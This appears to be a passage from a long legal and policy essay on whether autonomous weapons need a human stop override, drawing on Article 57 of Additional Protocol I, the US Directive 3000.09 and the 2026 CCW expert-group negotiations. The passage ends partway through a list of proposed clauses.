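Averages alone can mislead here, as another set of invented numbers shows. Suppose crewed weapons carry out 1,000 attacks in a campaign and 3% of them, about 30, are wrongful. Autonomous weapons carry out the same number of attacks, and normally only 0.5% are wrongful, but in one campaign out of a hundred a shared fault makes half of them wrongful. Autonomous weapons then average about 10 wrongful attacks per campaign, a third of the crewed average, but a campaign with the fault has 500.

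Scharre would emphasize the 500. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a human-controlled one, but he still considers the possible failure of a whole fleet a different kind of risk. He overstates the contrast with people a little, because soldiers who share a training course, a false intelligence report or a hatred can also fail together, and the Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same system.

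Autonomous weapons compare better when they have a stop override. If supervisors could halt the faulty weapons after 20 attacks, the bad campaign would have about 10 wrongful attacks instead of 500, and the average over all campaigns would fall from 10 to about 5. People who want these weapons on humanitarian grounds therefore have a strong reason to want the override too.

The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, already combines the two kinds of safeguard. Its software sets no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and an operator confirms that each target is a rocket or shell before the gun fires. The software tracks the aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the operator may notice something the programmers never considered.

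The humanitarian case still lacks its main evidence, a comparison of human and machine error rates in the same kind of fighting. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) left open whether machine targeting would save lives or cause more accidents, and said constant changes in the technology made the question hard to answer.

### The freedom not to shoot

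Even good evidence that machines make fewer mistakes would not satisfy everyone. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the laws of war as well as people do, or better. The two legal scholars still object to weapons that attack without human control. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never oblige anyone to carry them out.
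2. A soldier is therefore always free to spare a person whom the law allows them to kill.
3. This freedom is part of human dignity, both for the soldier and for the person in the soldier's sights, who can hope to be spared.
4. An autonomous weapon without human control removes the freedom, and may use force against every lawful target it finds.

Their main example, taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is an episode in George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because a man in that state seemed to be a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

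A force that calculated *V* in the obvious way would record Orwell's decision as a false stop and count it as a loss of 10 units. Shany and Shereshevsky would think the possibility of that decision worth protecting. They could accept the formula only if it added a term for the value of being able to show mercy, and they would probably doubt that anyone could put a number on that value.

Critics of arguments from compassion reply that soldiers also feel anger and fear, which lead them to kill people they should not. Shany and Shereshevsky concede this and base their argument on choice itself, whatever the motive. But a soldier's freedom of choice includes freedom to commit a crime. A weapon that withholds fire by default and gives people only a stop override limits this freedom better than a rifle does, because its supervisor can spare a lawful target but cannot make the weapon fire at a target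 its software has ruled out.

Such a weapon could also meet their definition of meaningful human control, which requires that a person be able to intervene at some point during the engagement, but not that the person do so often or well. Discussing software that only recommends targets, they argue that soldiers who usually defer to it keep their agency because they can still refuse. By that reasoning, a supervisor with a poor catch rate still has a choice, but one with only half a second to act does not. Their argument therefore makes *a* more important and *c* less important.

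Lee doubts that dignity deserves this much weight. War has always violated dignity through rape, torture and enslavement, and he sees no reason to treat autonomous weapons as a special case that outranks the rest. Existing weapons also leave little room for mercy. A gun crew firing at map coordinates 20 kilometres away never sees a man holding up his trousers, and nobody can call back the shell. Shany and Shereshevsky can answer that a person at least decided to attack, although an enemy soldier under the shell has no more hope of being spared than one attacked by a Harpy.

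The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Designers can make a weapon's rules stricter than the law. Arkin's ethical governor, for example, allows an attack only if an order requires it. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their case would be weaker against a machine that imitated human restraint, but they see few signs that states plan to build one. They also suggest that programmed mercy would be as scripted as the rest of the machine's behavior.

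They accept that autonomous weapons could outweigh the loss of choice if they did dramatically better than people and greatly reduced suffering, and they would expect states to make that case in legal reviews of new weapons. They do not say how large the improvement must be. In the invented campaign, relying on crews instead of autonomous weapons leads to about 20 more wrongful attacks, and the people killed in those attacks lose all choice.

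With a working link and enough time, a force can have both the lower error rate and a person who can stop the attack. The two conflict when jamming has cut the link to a munition diving at a crewed radar. Nobody can then decide to spare the crew, but artillery fired instead might have killed both the crew and the people in the ambulance.

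## Whether the laws of war require the ability to stop an attack

No treaty in force expressly requires an autonomous weapon to have an override that lets a human stop it. The closest rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack, and lawyers disagree about how it applies to a weapon that finds its own targets.

### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 opens with a duty to take "constant care" in military operations to spare civilians and civilian objects. Operations include more than attacks, so this duty covers a munition's search for a radar regardless of when the attack begins.

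Article 57(2)(a) puts further duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. To avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, they must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. If a supervisor can call back only one of two suitable munitions, the commander must therefore take that difference into account.

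Article 57(2)(b) requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once "it becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The provision does not specify who must act. It also lacks the word "feasible", which appears in the duties to verify targets and choose weapons carefully.

Customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law, also binds countries outside the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel. Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) treats Article 57(2) as customary law that applies to every state. The US Air Force had put the article's wording on choice of weapons into a manual by 1976, a year before states adopted the Protocol. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*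 (2026, updating an October 2025 position paper) cites a customary rule that matches Article 57(2)(b) but describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, a qualification that matters for weapons that nobody can call back.

### When an attack begins and who has to notice

Suppose a munition searches for 20 minutes, finds a radar and dives for 17 seconds. If the attack begins at activation, the duty to suspend it could last more than 20 minutes. If the attack begins when the munition selects the radar, the duty lasts 17 seconds, and no human decides on the attack at the moment it starts.

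The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. It considers each engagement a separate attack and holds that all of them begin at activation. It reasons that only humans can make the legal assessments, and that activation is the last point at which they can be sure of making them. It also points to the 1996 mines protocol, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

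This does not settle how long the duty to stop an attack lasts. Jensen writes that people must keep applying the law until they launch an attack. That could mean their duty ends when they activate the weapon, which is when the ICRC thinks the attack begins.

The phrase "becomes apparent" raises a separate problem, because something has to be apparent to someone. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack" (*Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, 1998). *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* (Oslo Law Review, 2018) leaves assessments under these rules to the reasonable military commander's discretion.

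On either account, if a patrol sees an ambulance beside the radar, the duty does not arise until the patrol's report reaches someone who can act on it. The patrol should still send the report. According to the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law on cyber operations that Jensen quotes, people not involved in the decision must take appropriate steps if they learn that an attack would be unlawful.

The law is harder to apply when only the munition's software has identified the ambulance. Nothing has become apparent to any person, yet it would be strange if the weapon could lawfully attack anyway. The simplest answer is that whoever planned the attack should have made the munition hold fire for ambulances, which was a feasible precaution if the software could recognise them.

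### A duty only while someone can stop the attack

On the narrowest reading, Article 57(2)(b) applies only while an attack can be stopped, so a weapon that nobody can call back is as lawful as an artillery shell. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who wrote that the essence of a projectile weapon, ever since the first thrown rock, is "the inability to suspend and abort the attack after launch". Armies fired shells and bullets long before the Protocol was adopted in 1977, and nobody reads it as a ban on them. The British declaration and the customary rule also support this reading, because both limit the duty to what people can actually do.

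But a searching munition can search for half an hour and attack a radar that nobody knew was there, whereas a gun crew fires at a place that someone has chosen, using information that may be a minute old when the shell lands. Suppose an average of one civilian vehicle an hour stops beside a radar in every 100 square kilometres. The chance that at least one stops beside a radar in the munition's 40-square-kilometre search area is about 18% during a 30-minute search and 63% during the two and a half hours that a Harpy can fly. The commander cannot know which vehicle will stop or when, but can foresee that one might.

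The narrow reading also seems to reward forces for buying weapons without a radio link, because nobody can have a duty to stop an attack that they have no means of stopping. The ICRC responds by citing the earlier duty to choose weapons carefully. It argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If the commander also has a crewed aircraft or a munition that a supervisor can stop, the law may require the commander to use it instead.

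How often it would do so depends on what "feasible" means. Britain's declaration defines it as practicable in all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC's online casebook mentions the protection of the attacker's own forces, the alternatives available, and the need to save some weapons for targets more important or more dangerous to civilians. A commander whose radio signals would reveal the control station to enemy artillery has a good argument for using a munition without a link. The argument is much weaker if the enemy cannot detect the signals and a recallable munition is available in the same truck.

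### A duty to keep the means of stopping

Supporters of a broader duty emphasise the word "constant". The Tallinn Manual takes it to mean that the duty continues throughout an operation and requires "situational awareness at all times". The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia likewise says that forces cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. A commander who launches a munition with no camera or communications link can take care only before the launch. If care must be constant, someone must be able to learn new facts and act on them for as long as the munition is searching for a target.

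The objection is that Article 57(1) does not prescribe any particular measure. A commander can also take care in advance by choosing a small area, a short search and a place with no roads. States have repeatedly written special rules for weapons left unattended, which suggests they did not think a general duty of care was enough. A 1907 treaty allowed unanchored naval contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The 1996 protocol on landmines added requirements for fences and monitoring, and limits on how long a mine can work.

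Those same treaties give the broader reading some support, because they required states to provide another safeguard when they lost control of a weapon. The 1907 rule resembles continuous consent, but with a very long time limit. The ICRC takes a similar approach to autonomous weapons. It argues that designers need to let users monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time, but it allows for weapons without this ability if they have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them and a backup that deactivates them. So even the ICRC does not interpret the present law as banning every weapon that nobody can stop. But self-destruction at the end of the search would not protect an ambulance that arrived in the fifth minute.

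### Whether a machine can do the stopping

Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He wants lawyers to ask for the best possible application of the rules instead of the best "humanly possible" one. If a munition's software detects an ambulance, finds that the harm would be excessive and breaks off, the attack stops as the rule requires. An onboard check can also work when jamming has cut the link to a supervisor, or in the last seconds of a dive, when a supervisor would be too slow.

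The ICRC replies that the law places these duties on people, who may use technical tools but cannot hand over the legal judgement to them. A sensor or a self-deactivation device does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. The wording of Article 57 supports the ICRC's view more clearly for the duties of "those who plan or decide" than for the duty in Article 57(2)(b), which does not specify who must cancel the attack.

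A more practical difficulty is that people may have information the weapon lacks. Suppose the patrol can see the ambulance but the munition has only a radar seeker. Jensen thinks that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on "either evidence provided externally or on evidence developed internally". If he means that a weapon must respond to both kinds of evidence, it needs a way to receive messages, which amounts to a stop override. If he means that one kind is enough, the munition could lawfully hit the ambulance while the patrol watched, unable to stop it. The stricter interpretation makes more sense and fits his own example, in which a person monitors the target of a planned cyberattack and reports any changes to the commander.

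Jensen also accepts that machines cannot yet match human judgement, so his claim is mainly about what the law would permit if they could. A weapon that withholds fire by default avoids some of that problem, because it can hold fire whenever it cannot determine whether a target is lawful. The Protocol similarly requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Britain applies this rule only to substantial doubt and does not let it override a commander's duty to protect troops, so such a weapon could hold fire where British forces would consider themselves free to attack.

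The most convincing view is that the law does not require every weapon to have a stop override, but that a commander needs better reasons for doing without one as the weapon searches for longer and over a wider area. An onboard check is a valuable precaution, but it does not remove the duty of people who have information the machine lacks and could stop it.

### Ambulance, surrender and air defence

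The three readings lead to different demands in practice:

| Situation | Duty only while stopping is feasible | Duty to keep the means of stopping | Machine may do the stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian ambulance stops beside a radar | A supervisor with no working link has no duty to stop the munition | Someone must be able to learn of the ambulance and call off the attack | The munition must detect the ambulance and hold if the harm would be excessive |
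| A soldier surrenders as an armed drone approaches | The supervisor must stop the drone if there is still time | Someone must be able to watch each approach and intervene | The drone must recognise the surrender |
| An air-defence system detects, identifies and fires at a target within 30 seconds | The crew need not stop what they cannot stop | The crew must be able to switch the system off during their watch | The software must reject a target that turns out to be protected |

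In the ambulance case, the duty to suspend the attack depends on whether the expected harm to the crew would be excessive compared with the value of destroying the radar. That value is much higher if the radar is guiding missiles. The ICRC accepts that when loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, a commander may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. The same danger to an ambulance crew could therefore make one strike unlawful but not another.

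Surrender is subject to a stricter rule. Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on a person who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, even if the attacker has not recognized it, so a force cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to look. The rule protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they do not then fight or try to escape, and soldiers too badly wounded to defend themselves.

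No gesture of surrender has the same meaning everywhere. The ICRC notes that states disagree even about the white flag, which France and Belgium treat as surrender and the United States and Canada treat as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may move much like one preparing to shoulder it. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, so the assessment a commander made when activating the weapon is of little use.

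The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury may violate the ban on denying quarter, which means conducting hostilities so as to leave no survivors.

Critics can fairly answer that a shell fired in a distant barrage cannot be called back when its target surrenders either. The comparison is less persuasive for a drone whose camera shows a man two metres away with his hands up, because someone chose to build a weapon that gets that close and still attacks regardless of what it detects. If the soldier raises his hands after the attack can no longer be stopped, no one can spare him, whichever reading of Article 57 is right.

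The Protocol's definition of an attack includes defensive violence, so an air-defence interception counts as an attack. If everything from detection to firing takes 30 seconds, the crew in the earlier worked example would be three seconds too late to stop the interception. They would then have to meet most of their legal duties in the hours before, by deciding when automatic mode is justified, checking which civilian flights are due and making sure they can switch the system off if an airliner strays off course.

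The detailed precautions in Article 57 mainly protect civilians on land. For a ship firing at an aircraft over open water, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths. These rules would cover an airliner but not a force's own aircraft, so the Patriot crews' mistaken attacks on allied jets did not breach the duty to spare civilians.

### Control over a weapon's effects

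The ICRC's wider argument is that the law already requires users to control a weapon's effects, whether or not they can stop it. The argument goes like this:

1. Humans must judge whether an attack is lawful.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.
3. The user must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active.
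4. The judgement must allow for all relevant changes that the user can reasonably foresee.
5. Nobody can do this without strict limits on the targets, area, duration and number of strikes.

The ICRC compares using a weapon to "blind firing" if users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. The ban on indiscriminate attacks forbids blind firing. The ICRC is especially worried about weapons whose software keeps learning after activation, which it thinks are probably indiscriminate by nature. In a report from a joint project with the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues set a slightly more forgiving standard, asking for "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects and an ability to limit them.

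The third step is the most demanding, because no commander can guarantee that every possible strike will be lawful. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm whose behaviour is predictable only as a matter of probability. But probability alone cannot make a weapon unlawful, since gunners also know only the odds of where each artillery shell will land.

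The better argument is that users may not know how likely an autonomous weapon is to make a mistake. Years of firing have shown how close a shell usually lands to its aim point. But recognition software can lose most of its accuracy in new scenery, as the tests on radar images showed, so a commander in unfamiliar terrain might have no idea how often it would be wrong. Commanders have refused to attack before because a weapon might malfunction. In the 1991 Gulf War, the British air commander twice vetoed targets for fear that a faulty weapon would cause severe harm nearby.

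The ICRC would limit targets to things that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other objects can change status too quickly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The loitering munition stays within this limit because it targets radars, but it would exceed another limit the ICRC wants in a new treaty, which would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present.

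That is a proposal for new law, and the ICRC does not claim that the present rules answer every question about autonomous weapons. Critics can say that its legal analysis does not clearly separate existing law from proposed law. Strict limits on area and time follow fairly directly from the duty to anticipate effects, but a complete ban on use near civilians goes further than the proportionality rule, which permits some incidental harm.

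### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 requires each party to the Protocol to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The review covers weapons that a state is studying, developing or buying, so it can take place years before anyone uses them. The United States has not joined the Protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains.

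Jensen regards the ability to cancel an attack as partly a design requirement, which the review should test. A reviewer of the loitering munition would then need to know when it passes its point of no return, whether the abort command works in autonomous mode and what the munition does when it loses its communications link. The reviewer would also need test results from the kinds of place where the force expects to use the weapon, because a demonstration on a clear day with a strong signal would show very little of this.

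A weapon may pass its legal review with conditions on its use. A munition without a communications link might be lawful against warships on the high seas but unsuitable for a valley with a main road through it. Commanders must still judge each attack, because an approved weapon can be used unlawfully.

Software updates make legal reviews harder because they keep changing the weapon. The ICRC holds that a state must conduct a new review if a modification alters how a weapon selects or engages targets. If a manufacturer updates its recognition software every two weeks, that could in principle require 26 reviews a year. Lawyers could reasonably approve a range of minor changes in advance, but somebody would have to show that each update is minor.

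Jensen admits that states do not always carry out the reviews they should. Article 36 also does not require them to publish the results, so outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone examined the abort function.

### Who answers for a failure to stop

The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

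Individual guilt is much harder to establish. The Protocol's gravest offences require a wilful act, and a disproportionate attack counts as one only if the attacker knew that the civilian harm would be excessive. A supervisor who recognises the ambulance, has time to stop the munition and deliberately lets it dive may have committed a war crime. A supervisor who missed the ambulance while watching another screen probably has not, even if that was careless. A supervisor who tried to stop the munition after jamming had cut the link did nothing wrong.

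Military discipline can cover some of the cases that criminal law leaves out. Jensen cites the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who argues that inquiries, administrative sanctions and institutional reforms deserve more attention because they do not depend on proving criminal intent. The reprimand an Army board recommended after the F/A-18 shootdown was an administrative sanction. An inquiry can also lead to changes in training or equipment, which may prevent future mistakes more effectively than a conviction would.

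Under *command responsibility*, a superior can be criminally liable for a subordinate's crime only if the superior knew, or had information that should have shown, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, and failed to take feasible measures to prevent or punish it. This doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot intend anything, and a mistake by its human supervisor may not be a crime. The commander can still be directly responsible for activating a munition despite knowing, for example, that it could not tell ambulances from missile launchers.

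Jensen thinks there is no accountability gap, because "those who plan or decide upon an attack" includes people at every level of command. When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and several others worried that these words would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged higher up. Most delegations still preferred a single rule that would also cover close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide.

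Jensen also describes a scenario from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot can't see the target because of bad weather. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance, and does no legal analysis. Others have done that work, so responsibility in ordinary air attacks is already spread across many people.

However, spreading responsibility does not ensure that anyone is to blame. The programmer may have met the specification, the reviewer may have relied on honest tests, and the commander and supervisor may both have acted reasonably on what they knew. Jensen also includes people in research and production, but it is a stretch to say that an engineer who trained a classifier three years earlier "decided upon" an attack on a particular radar.

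People who use an override leave clearer evidence than people who fail to use one. An officer has to act deliberately to make a weapon fire after its software has blocked the attack, and Arkin's design would also require the officer to acknowledge each warning first. If the target turned out to be an ambulance, prosecutors would have good evidence of what the officer knew. To show that a supervisor wrongly failed to stop an attack, they would need to prove what was on the screen, what the supervisor understood and that a command could have arrived in time, which may be impossible without a recording.

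A supervisor who wrongly stops an attack rarely breaks the laws of war, but superiors may punish the supervisor if soldiers die as a result. The threat of punishment can distort a supervisor's judgement. If an army punishes people for every needless stop but treats wrongful attacks as technical faults, its supervisors will learn not to stop attacks.

The opposite danger is that the supervisor takes the blame for everything. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control may absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the institution behind it. Enemark makes a similar argument about weapons in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*. He thinks it is unfair to blame a "predesignated scapegoat"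 who could neither understand what the AI was doing nor intervene, and that doing so leaves the real cause of the error unaddressed.

The worry applies to human approval as well. The Lieber Institute's article describes accounts from Gaza in which Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each target the Lavender system generated before authorising a strike. Lavender recommended people to attack and was not an autonomous weapon, but a person who approves targets that quickly has legal authority with little chance to use it well.

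Britain's reading of Article 57(2)(b) suggests that a fair test for blame is whether a person had both the authority to stop the attack and a practical possibility of doing so. A supervisor who is watching ten munitions over a weak link and has two seconds to notice an ambulance has the authority but hardly the possibility. The officer who assigned ten munitions to one supervisor had time to consider that decision and could have assigned three.

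## What states have required and negotiated

Lawyers disagree about whether existing law requires a stop override, so states that want one in every autonomous weapon would have to write the requirement down. The United States has had its own rules on autonomous weapons since 2012. In Geneva, states spent three years drafting a text that could become an international instrument, and in the final week of talks they were still arguing about what people must be able to do after a weapon is activated.

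### What the US directive requires

The central rule of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is that an autonomous weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have a stop override, and it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates. A commander might therefore exercise enough judgment entirely before activation, by choosing the place and time of a search.

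The Lieber Institute's article on American policy describes a stricter rule, under which commanders and operators must be able to intervene in a weapon's functions and override them when necessary. The directive's wording does not support this as a general requirement. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes operator-supervised weapons but "is not limited to" them, so the Pentagon evidently expected some to have no supervisor.

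Two other provisions come closer to requiring an override. The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions, although these might be usable only before launch. Weapons that use AI are also subject to the Pentagon's AI principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. This would help if a munition designed to attack radars started attacking lorries. It is less clear that it would help if the munition dived at a radar with an ambulance beside it, because the munition may be doing what its designers intended.

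The directive does more to encourage supervision through its approval process. Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the armed forces field it. Supervised weapons can skip this review if they defend people or equipment against attacking objects:

| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Drone whose operator selects each target | Not required |
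| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | Not required |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from drones | Not required |
| Supervised gun that selects and fires at people attacking a base | Required |
| Radar-hunting munition that a supervisor can stop | Required |
| Radar-hunting munition that nobody can stop | Required |

The exemption for defensive guns resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal and shares its weakness, because it relies on supervision where supervisors have the least time to act. However, it keeps their task narrow. A stop override does not change whether munitions that hunt radars need the review, but it could help them pass. Before development, the officials must verify that the design and the plans for using it account for the risks to people and objects that are not targets.

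Before fielding, reviewers must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming would help if fifty munitions shared a faulty target library, but only for those still on the ground. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when a force is most likely to want a weapon that works under jamming.

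The directive has no separate rule for a lost link. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of "failure", and designers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The 2023 version omits the 2012 rule that stopped semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets after losing contact. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a drone designed to choose its own targets once its link fails is an autonomous weapon under the directive's definitions and needs the senior review.

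The 2023 version is stricter in another respect. The Department of Defense's 2012 text required a weapon to break off or seek operator input if it could not complete an engagement within the intended time. The new version also requires this if the weapon cannot complete the engagement within the intended area or other limits on its use, which is an improvement for munitions that search for targets. According to Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, this was the first major update to the policy since 2012 (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*).

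The 2023 version still appears to be in force. June's presidential memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for an update, but no new text seems to have been published by early December. The memorandum's stated aim is to speed up the military use of AI, so a revision could make approval easier. Just Security argued for more modest changes, mainly clearer definitions. It asked, for example, whether a swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation may hunt the individual tanks after the formation scatters.

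### What "and/or" conceded

The Geneva expert group began its latest round of work in 2024. Its mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft known as the rolling text, which delegations revised over two and a half years.

By 18 December 2025, the draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. It listed measures that states should take, including ensuring that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms by which they destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

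The wording "and/or" requires only one of the two safeguards, whereas "and" would have required both for every weapon. A munition with a 30-minute timer and no radio link would comply, even though nobody could call it back if an ambulance arrived. So would a supervised munition with no timer, even though jamming could block the operator's signal and leave the munition searching until its fuel ran out.

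By treating a timer as an alternative to a human stop, the draft gave up the human stop as a minimum standard. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a ship's gun that its crew can switch off hardly needs to destroy itself, and a mine on the deep ocean floor may have no practical way to receive a command. But while a timer limits how long a weapon is dangerous even if the link fails, it can't respond to something nobody foresaw, as a person with a working link can.

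Other wording weakened the measure further. Under the draft, states "should" take it, and the list of measures was not exhaustive, so a state could claim to have achieved the same result another way. The draft also did not define "timely". For the loitering munition, "timely" could mean before the point of no return in a particular dive or only before the end of the search.

The measure seems to have become shorter by the final session. Human Rights Watch (2026) described it as the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and several delegations described it in similar terms. Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the measure, along with an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters. If the measure no longer mentioned self-destruction, it was closer to a stop override, although "neutralise" could still cover a device that works by itself.

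### Ireland's wording

On 1 September 2026, delegations debated four linked paragraphs on the human role. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of that afternoon's debate, so the wording of individual speeches is not fully reliable, but the positions are clear.

The chair had suggested that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of an attack that it would comply with the law. Ireland accepted in its text that constant direct control was unnecessary, but wanted to go further than the chair by requiring people, "throughout the operation of the system", to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment".

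If an ambulance stopped beside the radar 20 minutes into the search, a commander who had properly judged the search lawful at activation could claim to have done enough under the chair's wording. Ireland's wording would still require someone to be able to act on a new judgement.

Singapore objected that the proposal seemed to require constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in practice. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully.

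Finland also thought the wording implied some continuous direct control, because it could mean that an operator must be able to intervene at any moment. Its delegate argued that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous weapon's onboard control can abort an attack after a human no longer can. Finland was willing to accept Ireland's proposal without the words about the operation of the system.

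Israel had the broadest objection. It had long opposed the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers might take it to mean continuing control over the weapon. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate, without supervising every stage. Israel also opposed the chair's milder wording, saying that the law does not require a human determination for each use. It proposed that people exercise control directly or indirectly, as long as the weapon's use complies with the laws of war. This would have made a lawful result the only condition, and no one would have had to assess the attack beforehand.

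Norway replied that Singapore had misread the proposal. It argued that if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment, but this does not require constant control. Norway also thought the chair's text wrongly suggested that a decision before activation is always enough, when the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. It proposed adding that people must be able to act on their judgements "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

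Pakistan made a related point about the phrase "provided they determine". A state could make that determination in good faith and then claim to have met the requirement, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan also distinguished taking care from being able to intervene. A commander can take great care when launching a munition that nobody can stop, but that care does not enable anyone to protect an ambulance that arrives later.

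Norway and Pakistan had the better argument about what Ireland was trying to achieve, but Finland's point about the wording was fair. Read literally, "throughout" includes the last second of a weapon's dive, when no human command can work. The fear of continuous supervision also had some basis, since Sri Lanka told the same meeting that real-time control was necessary and that letting weapons operate without continuous oversight undermined the laws of war.

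Finland's argument about onboard control is only partly convincing. In the earlier example of a diving munition, a person needed 11.5 seconds to notice the ambulance and get a stop command to the weapon. Software could react much faster, so it could abort later in the dive. However, a munition close to the ground can no longer pull out of its dive, so the Finnish delegate was wrong to claim that software could abort "at any point". Software also cannot react to an ambulance that only a patrol has seen.

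Finland's proposed cut would also have removed most of the proposal's effect. Without the words about operation, a commander could claim that setting a small search area and a short timer before launch gave effect to a judgement. Norway's version was the best compromise on offer because it tied the power to intervene to changes that require a new judgement. It could have been clearer still by stating that the duty ends at the point of no return, and that weapons too fast for human intervention need tighter limits before activation.

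### Control by whom

A separate argument arose after the chair changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", a change that Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom supported. "Human" can describe both nouns in the original phrase but describes only "judgment" in the new one.

Pakistan warned that readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. The worry was reasonable, since the United Kingdom had already argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control a weapon may need, and Finland later used the phrase "self-control of the system" to describe an onboard abort. Human Rights Watch wanted the text to link "human" to both words. If "control" includes the weapon's own checks, a state could cite software that withholds fire by default as its means of control and omit the human stop.

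The new order made agreement easier for the United States, which had rejected the term "human control" in March. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States had proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

Norway did not insist on the old word order as long as the rest of the package made clear that people must be able to direct and limit the weapon. This was sensible, because the chair's next sentence already stated that human beings exercise the control, and a specific duty to ensure that people can stop a weapon would protect them better than the placement of an adjective.

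### Feasible, or as needed

Delegations also disagreed about whether the list of measures should be binding. The ICRC called the measures a minimum baseline and pointed out that the deactivation measure required only that users "can" switch a weapon off, not that they do so. Belgium and Bangladesh wanted the measures to be obligations. Israel, Canada and Australia saw them as tools to use when circumstances require. Norway and Pakistan were willing to accept the chair's introduction to the list, which made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

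Ukraine, whose drones often finish their attacks after losing contact, supported keeping the list. Its support suggests that a country at war did not consider the measures unworkable, although Ukraine may have been relying on the same ambiguity.

The United States offered the most detailed alternative, according to the United Nations transcript. It considered three measures always necessary, namely a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. Deactivation and intervention belonged to a different group, because they are sometimes not feasible. It proposed two clauses for them:

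- States would take feasible measures to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose for which they activated it.
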